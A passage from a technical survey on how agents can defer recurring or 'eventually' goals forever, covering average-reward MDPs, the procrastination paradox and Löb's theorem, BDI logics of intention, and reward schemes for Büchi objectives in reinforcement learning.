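| 1 a and a b, 2 a's and a b, 3 a's and a b, … | 7.5 | 1 | yes |
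| a forever | 10 | 1 | no |

An agent that maximises the average can thus do its duty more and more rarely without lowering that average. It doesn't need to do so if the average only has to be strictly above a threshold. Dantam and Mayr (2026) show in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games* that a finite MDP then always has an optimal policy that is memoryless and randomised. If the average has to be at least equal to the threshold, the agent may need infinite memory. For example, the letter-writing agent can keep its average above 0.99 by writing b with probability 0.5% at each step, but for an average of at least 1, the share of b's has to shrink to zero.

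Kazemi and colleagues apply the average-reward version to learning agents. Their method seeks the highest average reward among policies that are optimal for an absolute liveness goal, in environments where every state is reachable from every other. In the letter-writing example, a learned policy with finite memory can approach an average reward of 1 but not reach it.

### Deferral by re-planning

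The fixed switch works only if the agent keeps to its plan. Suppose it makes a new plan at every step. At step 1 it adopts "50 a's, then b's" and writes the first a. At step 2 it faces the same problem, because what it has already written affects neither the duty nor the rewards to come, so it adopts "50 a's, then b's" again and writes another a. Every plan it makes would fulfill the duty and is worth 9.95, yet it never writes b.

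The greedy agent in the two-state system also carried out only the first action of each plan, but it was indifferent between going and staying. The letter-writing agent has a strict preference. A plan that starts with b is worth less than 9, so breaking ties at random would not help.

The gain from re-planning also grows as the duty approaches. After one step, the rest of the old plan is worth 9.943 and a fresh plan is worth 9.948, so switching gains only 0.005. With 10 a's left, the old plan is worth 6.5, and when the first b is due it is worth nothing. An agent that re-plans only for a substantial gain would therefore follow the plan for a while and abandon it before the first b.

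The random switch still works when the agent re-plans, as long as p stays the same, because every new plan has the same chance of starting with a b. But a smaller p always earns more reward. If the agent starts with p at 0.5% and halves it each time it re-plans, the chance that it ever writes a b is at most 1%.

Hahn and colleagues suggest that reward machines can model Ulysses contracts, in which an agent restricts its own later choices, as Ulysses did by having his crew tie him to the mast. The recurring goal is the contract and the rewards are the temptations. The rope held Ulysses throughout the song, but "infinitely often" doesn't bind the agent at any particular step. An agent that re-plans also needs a commitment it cannot reset, such as a fixed date for the switch.

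Re-planning can also produce endless deferral without any recurring duty. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, calls one such case the "Procrastinator's Peril". Each day an agent either plays, for a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, or works, for a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. It values a plan by adding the two discounted sums:

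| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work every day | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start working tomorrow. The next day it faces the same table and plays again, so it ends up following the worst of the four plans.

This happens because the agent's preferences change. Today, it values playing tomorrow at 0.25 and working tomorrow at 0.27, so it intends to work. When tomorrow comes, it values playing at 0.5 and working at 0.3, so it plays. This violates dynamic consistency, the condition that an agent's preferences today about tomorrow's actions match its preferences tomorrow. Pitis proves that if objectives may have different discount factors, no way of combining them satisfies dynamic consistency together with standard axioms of rational choice and the rule that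 the agent is indifferent between options that are equally good under every objective. Pitis avoids the problem by letting rewards depend on the agent's past, for example so that repeated play stops earning anything, which takes one extra parameter per objective.

The letter-writing agent has one discount factor and ranks the possible futures the same way at every step, so it is dynamically consistent, but it still defers forever. The procrastinator has a best plan, worth 3.20, and would get that value by sticking to it. The letter-writing agent can also stick to a plan, but whichever one it picks, a plan with a later first b would have been better.

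### "Eventually" with infinitely many states

The infinite MDPs in the first section had no best policy for a goal that recurs. A single "eventually" goal with no other rewards can have the same problem. *How to Play in Infinite MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that climbs a ladder and has to leave it at some rung to try for a target. The higher it climbs, the better its chance. In a version that Kiefer and colleagues tell about Odysseus, acting at the i-th opportunity succeeds with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁱ. Waiting until the seventh gives him a 99.2% chance, and waiting for the next is always better still, but if he waits forever he fails, so no policy is best. *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2017) points out that this can happen even if every state has finitely many successors. A discount restores a best policy here, but makes Odysseus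 act earlier, with a lower chance of success. With λ = 0.9 per opportunity, he does best to act at the third, where his chance is only 87.5%.

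## An agent that trusts its successors to press a button

An agent can follow a stricter rule than any agent in the last two sections and wait only when it has a proof that the goal will still come about. The procrastination paradox, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in a short technical report called *The Procrastination Paradox*, shows that such an agent may also wait forever. The report came out of a December 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, according to MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013).

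### The argument for leaving it to the next agent

Suppose there is an endless line of agents, one for each step. Each can press a button or leave it alone, and each counts the outcome as a success if it or any later agent presses the button, however late. The agents may be separate machines, or one machine that keeps rewriting its own program. They all follow the same rule: an agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it. Agent 1 reasons as follows:

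1. Agent 2 follows the same rule, so it either presses the button or has a proof that a later agent will.
2. If agent 2 presses the button, the goal is met.
3. If agent 2 has a proof, then what it has proved is true, so a later agent presses the button and the goal is met.
4. Either way a later agent presses the button, so agent 1 can leave it alone.

Agent 2 reasons in the same way about agent 3, agent 3 about agent 4, and so on, and nobody ever presses the button.

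The first two steps use only the rule that the agents follow, but step 3 requires trust, because it assumes that agent 2's proof system proves only true things. One common explanation of the error is that the argument is an induction without a base case. Agent 1's proof relies on agent 2's, which relies on agent 3's, and so on, and none of them relies on an actual press. Every agent here has proved something false, unlike the agent in the two-state system, whose values were correct but tied.

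Agent 1 often can't work out what agent 2 will do, for a reason Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explained in a 2013 paper on self-modifying AI. If an agent could compute a more intelligent successor's choices in advance, it would already be just as intelligent. Similarly, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves, but they knew that its moves were chosen to win. An agent therefore needs some general reason to trust its successor's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents look for this reason in formal proofs. Demski, in *Understanding Trust*, studies the same question for agents that maximise expected utility.

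### Why an agent can't fully trust a copy of itself

In logic, a theory consists of axioms and everything that follows from them. It is *sound* if everything it proves is true. For step 3, agent 1's theory has to prove the statement "if agent 2's theory proves φ, then φ", where φ is the sentence "a later agent presses the button". Full trust means proving the corresponding statement for every sentence.

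Now suppose that both agents use the same theory T. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, says that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. We can derive it from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory with a modest amount of arithmetic proves its own consistency:

- Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Add "not φ" to T as a new axiom.
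- The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ. This amounts to proving that the enlarged theory is itself consistent.
- By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent. So "not φ" contradicts T, which means that T proves φ.

A theory that fully trusts itself therefore proves every sentence, including 0 = 1.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple agent that shows both sides of this problem. An untrusted program suggests an action, with a proof that the action has at least as much expected utility as a fixed fallback. The agent checks the proof, then takes the action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise. In the button problem, the fallback is to press, which has utility 1. Doing nothing leaves the agent unchanged, so the utility of doing nothing is whatever the same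 agent achieves at the next step. If the agent's theory includes full trust in itself, the four-step argument becomes a valid formal proof and the agent does nothing forever.

If the agent uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, this proof fails at step 3 and the agent presses the button. But the same failure prevents it from approving obviously safe rewrites, including one that leaves its program unchanged. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares regard the obstacle as what prevents the procrastination paradox in ZFC, and warn that any method of removing it must not bring the paradox back.

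*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives another case where an agent without self-trust gets stuck. Let S be the agent's theory, and consider the claim "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in S" for each number n. S proves that each of these claims is provable in S. If the claim is true, a finite computation proves it, and if it is false, S is inconsistent and proves everything. But S can't prove that all the claims are true, because that would prove its own consistency. Weaver considers letting the agent act on "S proves A" as well as on a proof of A. The agent may then prove "A is true, or S proves A" without proving either half, though either half would justify acting. Agent 1 faces a disjunction of the same form, because agent 2 either presses or has a proof.

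The obstacle also affects the usual logics of knowledge and belief in game theory, computer science and philosophy. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), these logics become inconsistent once they can express sentences that refer to themselves. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this.

### Lines of successors that must end

The simplest way around Löb's theorem is to give each successor a weaker theory. Fallenstein and Soares start with ZFC as T₀ and form each Tₙ₊₁ by adding soundness axioms for Tₙ. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, and so on down to T₀. In the button problem, this lets the agent postpone pressing the button seven times. At the eighth step it uses ZFC and presses, because the sequence has no weaker theory for a successor to use.

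The general reply to the paradox is that the successors should form a *well-founded* order, one with no infinite descending chain. The induction then has a base case, and some agent presses the button. A finite universe makes the order well-founded automatically. If there are a million steps, the last agent has no successor and has to press. Every earlier agent can prove this, and the finite horizon gives none of them a reason to press sooner, so the button may go unpressed until step 1,000,000.

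Critics have asked whether the paradox matters, since no real line of agents is infinite. One answer is that a person sees immediately that somebody has to press the button, even in the infinite case. A formal model that doesn't capture this reasoning is harder to rely on elsewhere.

A well-founded order doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance. Suppose the first agent has the label ω, the first ordinal after all the finite numbers, and every successor must have a smaller label. The second agent can then have any finite label, such as a million, and the countdown starts from there. Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism* is a related device in which an agent reasons as if the line ends after κ steps, without giving κ a value.

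With the countdown, the agent's theory gets weaker with each successor, and the last agent can't approve any rewrite by this method. This is acceptable if the only task is to press a button once, but it seriously limits a system that has to patrol forever while improving itself. Fallenstein and Soares do not consider the countdown a satisfactory solution. *Self-referential theories* (2020) studies families of true theories that refer to one another, including families with a well-founded order. It also recalls a different tradeoff, in which a true theory can state its own truth, and a truthful machine can know its own exact code if it doesn't also have to know that it is truthful.

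For some goals, the agents' order must be well-founded. Suppose the agents receive a number at each step, and the goal is that one of them presses the button whatever infinite sequence of numbers arrives. The claim that they will meet this goal is about all infinite sequences, a type of claim that logicians call Π¹₁. In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) considered series of theories that all include a standard set of axioms about sets of numbers. They proved that if none of the theories proves a false Π¹₁ claim, and each proves that the next has this property, then the series must end. An endless line of agents therefore can't each trust the next to this degree unless some of their theories prove false Π¹₁ claims.

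### An endless series and the press that never comes

Löb's theorem applies when a theory trusts itself, so it doesn't rule out an endless series T₁, T₂, T₃, … in which each theory proves that the next one is sound. But a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, presented in Yudkowsky's report, makes such a series useless for the button problem. If all the theories extend Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers, every one of them has only nonstandard models.

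A model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's axioms are true. The standard model of PA consists of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Nonstandard models contain these numbers plus elements larger than all of them.

The paradox itself leads to the theorem. Suppose a program can list the theories, and agent n uses Tₙ:

1. By the four-step argument, each Tₙ proves "an agent after n presses the button". So every agent leaves the button alone.
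2. Each of these proofs is finite, so anyone can check it. T₁ can therefore prove "agent 2 does not press", "agent 3 does not press", and so on for each ordinary number.
3. But T₁ also proves "some agent after agent 1 presses".

These statements can't all be true of the ordinary numbers. They can still be consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many of them, and a finite list always leaves later agents who might press. In the same way, no finite observation refutes "eventually". Any model of T₁ must contain an agent who presses, and that agent's number must be larger than every ordinary number. In such a model, "somebody presses the button at some step" is true, but that step comes after every step anyone could count to.

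Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, present an example of such a series by the logician Albert Visser. If none of the first n possible proofs derives a contradiction from ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice), the nth theory includes the statement that the next theory is sound. Otherwise, it contains only some basic arithmetic. Assuming that ZF is consistent, the second case never arises, so the series continues forever and all its theories are consistent. But each theory proves that ZF contains a contradiction, which would end the series somewhere. In a model of the theory, the proof of this contradiction has a nonstandard number, like the agent who presses the button.

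### What an endless line can trust

Agents may not need to trust their successors about everything. MIRI's list also includes a report by Fallenstein on an endless series of sound theories, each of which proves the next is consistent. Łełyk and Walsh credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with a result of this kind.

If a consistent theory proves a safety property, that property is true. Suppose a theory proved "the AI never destroys the world", but the AI destroys it at step 500. Computing step 500 would give a proof of the opposite within the same theory, so the theory would be inconsistent. This argument fails for "eventually" claims, because if nobody ever presses the button, no single step disproves the claim that someone eventually will. Agents that use Fallenstein's series can therefore approve rewrites without end if their goal is to keep something bad from happening,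 but this guarantee doesn't cover the goal of eventually pressing the button.

Later results extended this kind of trust. The table covers the case where a program can compute what happens at each step. It shows whether a program can list an endless series of theories in which each theory proves no false claims of a given form, and also proves that the next theory proves none.

| Goal | Form of the claim | Does such a series exist? |
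|---|---|---|
| Never be on the stairs | For every step, … | Yes |
| Press the button eventually | There is a step at which … | Yes |
| Visit the dock infinitely often | For every step there is a later step at which … | Yes |
| From some step on, stay in room B | There is a step such that, for every later step, … | No |

*On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) states the results for the second and fourth forms. The answer for the third form follows from an equivalence that Łełyk and Walsh recall, which implies that a theory with no false claims of the second form has none of the third either. They also show that there are series that reach the fourth form but that no program can list, though an agent couldn't use such a series.

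The paradox arises even though the button appears in the second row, because an agent in the paradox presses only if no proof of any length exists. "Agent n presses" is then a claim about every possible proof, so "some agent presses" has the form in the last row.

If the agents instead stop searching at some maximum proof length, a program can compute what each of them does, and the claim moves to the second row. Suppose they use a series of theories that prove no false claims of this form. Agent 1 leaves the button alone only if its theory proves that a later agent will press it, so in that case a later agent does press it, having found no short enough proof itself. But this doesn't limit how late the press comes. PA also can't prove in general that every theory in the series proves the next one reliable about such claims, although it can verify any particular case.

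Fallenstein and Soares turn the goal into a "for every step" claim by discounting later rewards. Suppose the first press earns a reward of 1, no step's reward exceeds 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.9. Adding up the discounted rewards from the first 44 steps is enough to show that waiting is worse, because all later rewards together add less than 0.1. A false claim that waiting is just as good therefore fails at a definite step, so a consistent theory can't prove it.

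### Probability 1 and no press

Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that it arises in almost the same form in a logic by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which assigns probabilities to sentences in order to avoid the Löbian obstacle.

Another version uses a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is above a given threshold, even if the program itself consults the oracle. If the probability exactly equals the threshold, the oracle may answer either way, which avoids contradictions of the "this sentence is false" type.

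Let Aᵢ be the event that agent i presses, and let Bᵢ be the output of a program that is supposed to report whether agent i or any later agent presses. The program computes Bᵢ as "Aᵢ or Bᵢ₊₁", and uses the oracle to sample Bᵢ₊₁ with the right probability instead of checking each later agent in turn. Agent i must press if the probability of Bᵢ₊₁ is below 1, and may press or not if it is 1.

Suppose that Bᵢ had a probability below 1. Then Bᵢ₊₁ would too, since Bᵢ is true whenever Bᵢ₊₁ is. Agent i would therefore have to press, which would give Bᵢ a probability of 1, contradicting the assumption. So every Bᵢ must have probability 1. But then no agent has to press, and the rules allow the case where none of them does. In that case, every agent is wrongly certain that a later agent will press.

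This can happen because the equation for Bᵢ refers only to the next agent. If nobody presses, setting every Bᵢ to 0 satisfies the equations, and so does setting every Bᵢ to 1. The correct meaning of "eventually" is the smallest solution, all 0s, but the oracle can use the other one.

A utility function that is continuous in time removes this freedom. Continuity means that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough, so very late actions hardly matter. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, leaving the button to the next agent is worth 0.9 times the next agent's value. If nobody ever presses, the value for agent 1 is at most 0.9, and also at most 0.9², 0.9³ and so on, so it must be 0. The agents can no longer keep believing that a later agent will press if none ever does, and each prefers to press immediately, as in the two-state system with a discount.

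However, a continuous utility function changes the goal. The later the button is pressed, the closer the outcome is to never pressing it, so a late enough press is worth almost nothing, even though the original goal counted it as a full success.

Continuity is harder to accept when the goal is for something good to last. If utility is continuous, a flourishing civilisation that dies out after a long enough finite time is almost as good as one that lasts forever. With a discount factor of 0.999 per year and equal value in each year before discounting, the same calculation as for the letter-writing agent shows that 4,603 years are worth more than 99% of an endless future. Someone who thinks that no finite length of time comes close to an endless one has to reject continuity, and with it this solution to the paradox.

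## Logics of intention that forbid deferring forever

Another response to endless postponement is to define a rational agent as one that doesn't postpone forever. Researchers in artificial intelligence did this around 1990, when they turned a theory by the philosopher Michael Bratman into formal logic. Bratman had argued in 1987 that intentions can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. An intention is part of a plan the agent has committed to, so it persists over time and rules out conflicting plans. A logic of intention therefore has to specify how long a commitment lasts.

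### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, built their logic around the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. Like LTL, the logic describes one history at a time. It adds BEL for what an agent believes and GOAL for what it has chosen to pursue. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, sets out the formulas. LATER p means that p is false now but true at some later step. An agent has p as a *persistent goal* if three clauses hold:

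1. GOAL(LATER p): the agent has chosen that p will come true later.
2. BEL(¬p): it believes that p is false now.
3. BEFORE(BEL(p) or BEL(G ¬p), ¬GOAL(LATER p)): if it ever stops having p as a goal for later, it must by then have come to believe that p is true or that p will never be true.

An agent's intention to perform an action is a persistent goal of having performed it just after believing that the agent was about to do so.

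Recurring goals don't fit this definition. "Visit the dock infinitely often" can't be false now and true later, because no finite stretch of history changes whether it is true. A patrolling agent therefore needs a new persistent goal for each visit. In 1992 the computer scientist Munindar Singh noticed the related problem that an agent that has just performed an action cannot intend to repeat it immediately, because it believes it has already done it. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, reply that each repetition should have its own intended outcome, as when a lumberjack means each stroke to cut deeper than the last.

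The third clause stops the agent from dropping the goal too early, but lets it keep the goal forever without acting. Cohen and Levesque therefore add an assumption, "no infinite persistence":

F ¬GOAL(LATER p)

At some step, in other words, the agent does not have p as a goal for later. From this they derive that a persistent goal eventually comes true under two conditions. The agent must always be *competent* about p, which means that whenever it believes p, p is true. And it must not come to believe, before dropping the goal, that p will never happen. The derivation goes as follows:

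1. By the assumption, there is a step at which the agent no longer has p as a goal for later.
2. By the third clause, it has by then believed either that p is true or that p will never be true.
3. The second condition rules out the belief that p will never be true, so at some step the agent believed p.
4. The agent is competent about p, so p was true at that step.

None of these steps mentions an action by the agent. Singh based an objection on this, and Creel quotes it. Suppose an agent has the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then Germany's chancellor, is on top of Mount Everest. The agent is always right when it believes that Kohl is there, and it never concludes that he won't get there. By the theorem, Kohl will reach the summit, even if neither he nor the agent tries and Kohl doesn't know about the goal.

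The theorem is valid because the definitions exclude every other case. If Kohl stays at home, the agent must either keep the goal forever, which violates the assumption, or drop it without one of the two permitted beliefs, which violates the third clause. In either case, the theory doesn't count the agent as rational. So the theorem gives no reason to expect a real agent with this goal to achieve it.

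### The axiom of no infinite deferral

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and desire, the three attitudes that give BDI its name. They also replace the single history with a tree of possible futures. A statement is "optional" if it is true on at least one path through the tree and "inevitable" if it is true on all of them. Their eighth axiom, "No Infinite Deferral", is

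INTEND(φ) → inevitable F ¬INTEND(φ).

Under this axiom, if an agent intends φ, then whatever happens, it will at some later step no longer intend φ. Since the axiom applies at every step, it amounts to the Büchi objective GF ¬INTEND(φ) on every path. This does not limit how long the agent holds the intention each time.

Rao and Georgeff point out that the axiom also covers intentions to maintain something. A robot that intends to stay off the stairs must eventually drop that intention. If this is a problem, they suggest restricting the axiom to intentions about actions. Some restriction is necessary in any case, because in their logic an agent intends every logical truth at every step, and the unrestricted axiom would require it to stop intending these truths.

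The axiom doesn't say when an agent may give up an intention, so Rao and Georgeff describe three commitment strategies:

- **Blind commitment:** the agent keeps the intention until it believes that it has achieved φ.
- **Single-minded commitment:** the agent keeps the intention until it believes that it has achieved φ, or no longer believes that φ is an option.
- **Open-minded commitment:** the agent keeps the intention until it believes that it has achieved φ, or no longer has φ as a goal.

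In symbols, blind commitment is

INTEND(inevitable F φ) → inevitable (INTEND(inevitable F φ) U BEL(φ)).

The "until" here is weaker than the one in the first section, because it also holds if the agent keeps the intention forever and never believes φ. It is only the safety part of the usual "until". The no-deferral axiom adds the liveness part by ruling out that case. A blindly committed agent therefore eventually believes that it has achieved φ. A single-minded agent does so if it continues to believe until then that φ is an option, and an open-minded agent does so if it keeps the goal until then. If the agent's beliefs are also true, it actually achieves φ.

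Rao and Georgeff concede that these results hold "independent of whether or not the agent acts intentionally", and that a real agent can't enforce the extra conditions on the single-minded and open-minded strategies. They therefore add a theorem that a single-minded agent eventually believes it has achieved φ if it performs only intended actions and keeps believing, as it acts, that φ is achievable. But the intended actions don't have to contribute to φ. An agent that intends to post a letter and spends every day watering plants on purpose still performs only intended actions, and only the no-deferral axiom rules out its doing this forever.

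The theorem does help with the "Little Nell" problem, which Drew McDermott described in 1982. An agent forms an intention, infers that carrying it out will achieve the goal, and drops the intention because the goal now seems taken care of. The agents in the procrastination paradox didn't press the button for a similar reason. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, the agent can also infer that it may fail if it stops acting on its intentions, so it has no reason to drop this one.

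### Posting a letter

Suppose an agent intends to post a letter. Each day it can post the letter or wait. The table shows which requirements different agents satisfy.

| What the agent does | No infinite deferral | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded | Does it post the letter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the intention, posts the letter on day 1,000, then drops the intention | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
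| Wrongly believes on day 3 that it has posted the letter, and drops the intention | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Stops believing on day 3 that it can post the letter, and drops the intention | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Stops wanting on day 3 to post the letter, and drops the intention | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Drops the goal and the intention every evening and adopts both again every morning | yes | no | no | yes | no |
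| Keeps the intention forever | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

Five of the six agents satisfy the no-deferral axiom, but only one posts the letter. The agent in the last row could satisfy the axiom by giving up, but it still wouldn't post the letter.

Blind commitment with true beliefs removes these ways out, because the agent may then drop the intention only after posting the letter. But requiring this agent to eventually give up the intention then means requiring it to eventually post the letter, which was the original goal. The axiom is itself a liveness property, so an agent that still has both the letter and the intention after 1,000 days, or any other finite number, has not yet broken any rule.

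The two logics differ in how they treat an agent that predicts its own procrastination. Suppose it realises on day 3 that it will never post the letter. In Cohen and Levesque's theory, an agent's goals have to be compatible with its beliefs about what will happen, so it has to drop the goal. It then doesn't post the letter, as it predicted. This agent satisfies the third clause and the assumption of no infinite persistence, and all its beliefs may be true. A single-minded agent in Rao and Georgeff's logic can't drop the intention for this reason. It may do so only if it no longer believes that posting the letter is an option, and expecting never to post it doesn't remove that option.

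### Criticisms and repairs

*Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* (Singh, 1991) argues that Cohen and Levesque's conditions for dropping a goal are too strict. Its example is Joe, who intends to go to Mars and then realises that he doesn't want to go through the training. Cohen and Levesque let an agent drop an intention if it has achieved the goal, believes it never can, or no longer has its reason for the intention. Joe may not meet any of these conditions. He hasn't reached Mars, he doesn't believe that he never could, and he may still want to be in the history books as a pioneer. Open-minded commitment would let him change his mind.

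Singh argues that loosening the conditions creates another problem. If an agent keeps an intention exactly as long as doing so is worthwhile, it has to reconsider at every moment, and the intention serves no purpose. Singh instead measures commitment by how much effort the agent is willing to make. Someone committed to being at the airport by 6 p.m. will try several times to hail a taxi, then perhaps rent a car, but shouldn't hijack a bus. The agent reconsiders only when it has gone well over its effort limit or has tried every easy, low-risk method it knows. This limits how long an agent keeps trying and failing, but if waiting takes no effort, an agent that never goes to the postbox never reaches its limit.

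Creel and colleagues respond to the Everest example by requiring the agent to do something at some point. They distinguish a weak intention, which is a persistent goal of bringing p about oneself, from a strong intention, which adds the belief that one is now carrying out a course of action that will achieve p. Their own axiom of "no infinite deferral" is

P-GOAL(p) and ¬BEFORE(BEL(G ¬p), ¬GOAL(LATER p)) → F STRONG-INTEND(p).

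P-GOAL(p) means that p is a persistent goal. If the agent drops this goal without having come to believe that p will never happen, it must at some step have a strong intention to achieve p. In the Everest example, the agent would have to believe at some step that it was carrying out actions that would get Kohl to the summit.

This axiom alone doesn't rule out an agent that keeps its goal forever. If the agent never drops the goal, BEFORE is trivially true, so the axiom's second condition fails and the axiom requires nothing. Together with the assumption of no infinite persistence, it requires every agent with a persistent goal to eventually either lose hope or form a strong intention. But the definition of a strong intention doesn't limit the length of the plan, so "wait ten days, then post the letter" qualifies if waiting counts as an action. The agent could also adopt this plan on day 1,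 abandon it on day 2 and lose hope on day 3. Creel and colleagues get a guarantee of success only by also assuming that the agent is right when it believes its plan will work.

Later work connects intentions more closely to actions. Khan and Lespérance extend a language for specifying agents with a model of how an agent's intentions help to determine its next actions. They show that an agent eventually achieves a goal if it is able and intends to achieve it, acts rationally and carries out its plans, and nothing interferes. *What do you really want to do?* (Gomez, Sridharan and Riley, 2020) makes "non-procrastination" a key principle of an architecture for robots that work with people. A rule that an agent must carry out an intended action at the first opportunity would be a safety property, unlike the axioms above. An agent that walked past an open postbox with the letter in its hand would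 break the rule at that step. But the rule would also forbid waiting for a good reason, such as to correct the address.

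## Turning a recurring goal into a chance of reaching a final state

An axiom against endless deferral is of little use to a designer who trains an agent by trial and error, because the agent needs rewards to learn from. For a Büchi objective, the obvious choice is to give a reward of 1 for every visit to an accepting state and discount as usual. The agent then collects reward for as long as it keeps visiting, and less if it delays. But this reward can also make the agent give up certain success for a chance of more frequent visits, as a comparison in the first section showed.

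### Paying for every visit

Voloshin and colleagues analyse a choice between two actions. Action A always leads to an accepting state, which the agent then revisits every second step. Action B leads with probability α to an accepting state that the agent revisits at every step, and otherwise to a state from which it can never succeed. Counting from the first possible visit, the expected discounted rewards are:

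- A: 1 + λ² + λ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − λ²)
- B: α(1 + λ + λ² + …) = α/(1 − λ)

Since 1 − λ² = (1 − λ)(1 + λ), B is worth more whenever α > 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.9 and α = 0.6, A is worth 5.26 and B is worth 6, so the agent chooses B and fails 40% of the time, although A never fails.

Making the agent more patient does not help, because the threshold 1/(1 + λ) falls towards 1/2 as λ approaches 1. Voloshin and colleagues state that B is worth more than A for every discount factor once α exceeds 1/2. This is slightly too strong, because their formulas also require λ > (1 − α)/α. With α = 0.6 and λ = 0.5, for instance, A is worth 1.33 and B only 1.2. For every α above 1/2, B is worth more once λ is close enough to 1, and no fixed λ prevents this for every α. Even with λ = 0.1, a gamble with a 95% chance of success is worth 1.06, while A is worth 1.01.

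The method is still in use. Hahn, Perez and colleagues write in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives* that a constant discount factor usually gives good results in practice but is not correct in general.

### One reward function for each Rabin pair

An earlier method, from *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014), tracks the goal with a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has one or more pairs of state sets (G, B). The automaton accepts a history if, for at least one pair, the run visits G infinitely often and B only finitely often. Each pair gets its own reward function, which is positive in G, negative in B and zero elsewhere. The agent learns one policy per pair, and the designer then checks whether any of these policies meets the goal with probability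 1.

Sadigh and colleagues stated that if some policy meets the goal with probability 1, then for at least one pair, every reward-maximising policy does too, provided that λ is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough.

Hahn and colleagues showed in 2018 that this guarantee fails in two ways. One counterexample resembles the choice between A and B. It has a single pair whose set B is empty, so nothing is penalised, and the agent gambles whenever the chance of success exceeds 1/2.

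The other has two pairs. A robot starts in one corner of a two-by-two grid. It must settle permanently in either of the two cells next to the start and never enter the diagonally opposite cell. "Rest" keeps the robot where it is. "Go" moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p, and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The robot can easily succeed by going once and then resting wherever it lands.

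Each pair, however, rewards only one of the two cells. Suppose the robot earns its reward in the row neighbour. It lands there with probability p. If it lands in the column neighbour instead, it goes again, which takes it back to the start with probability 1 − p and into the forbidden cell with probability p. Its chance x of ending up in the rewarded cell therefore satisfies

x = p + (1 − p)²x, so x = 1/(2 − p).

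The same calculation for the other pair gives 1/(1 + p). With p = 1/2, both chances are 2/3. Each learned policy fails one time in three at a task the robot could complete with certainty, and neither policy passes the designer's check.

### A small chance of finishing at each accepting transition

Hahn and colleagues replace the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has no pairs to choose between and nothing to penalise. They then add a new final state, t, to the product MDP. Every accepting transition now leads to t with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is between 0 and 1, and to its original destinations with their previous probabilities multiplied by ζ. The rest of the product MDP stays the same. The agent aims only to maximise its chance of ever reaching t. The reward machines described earlier use the same device in their duty copy.

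The probability that an agent takes k accepting transitions without reaching t is ζᵏ, which tends to 0 as k grows. An agent that keeps taking accepting transitions therefore reaches t with probability 1, while an agent that never takes one cannot reach t. In the example above, the agent reaches t with probability 1 if it chooses A and probability α if it chooses B, whatever the value of ζ. How often it takes accepting transitions affects only how long it needs to reach t. With ζ = 0.99, it needs 100 accepting transitions on average, which takes about 200 steps after choosing A, or about 100 after choosing B if that choice leads to t.

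As we saw, discounting is equivalent to a random clock that can stop at any step, and the agent fails if it stops before the goal is reached. Here the clock can stop only on accepting transitions, and the agent succeeds when it stops.

An agent that takes a few accepting transitions and then fails forever may also reach t by luck. To bound this error, fix a memoryless policy and let

- a be the probability that the policy meets the Büchi objective in the product,
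- p be its chance of reaching t,
- f be the expected number of accepting transitions that it takes before settling into a set of states that it never leaves.

Then a ≤ p ≤ a + (1 − ζ)f. In outline, the proof is:

1. In a finite product, the run settles into such a set with probability 1 and keeps revisiting all of it. If the set contains an accepting transition, the agent reaches t from there with probability 1. If it contains none, the agent cannot reach t from there.
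2. Every run that would settle into an accepting set therefore reaches t, either on the way or afterwards. So p is at least a.
3. The only other runs that reach t are those that would have settled into a non-accepting set but got to t on the way. With k accepting transitions on the way, the chance of this is 1 − ζᵏ, which is at most k(1 − ζ). Averaged over all runs, it is at most (1 − ζ)f.

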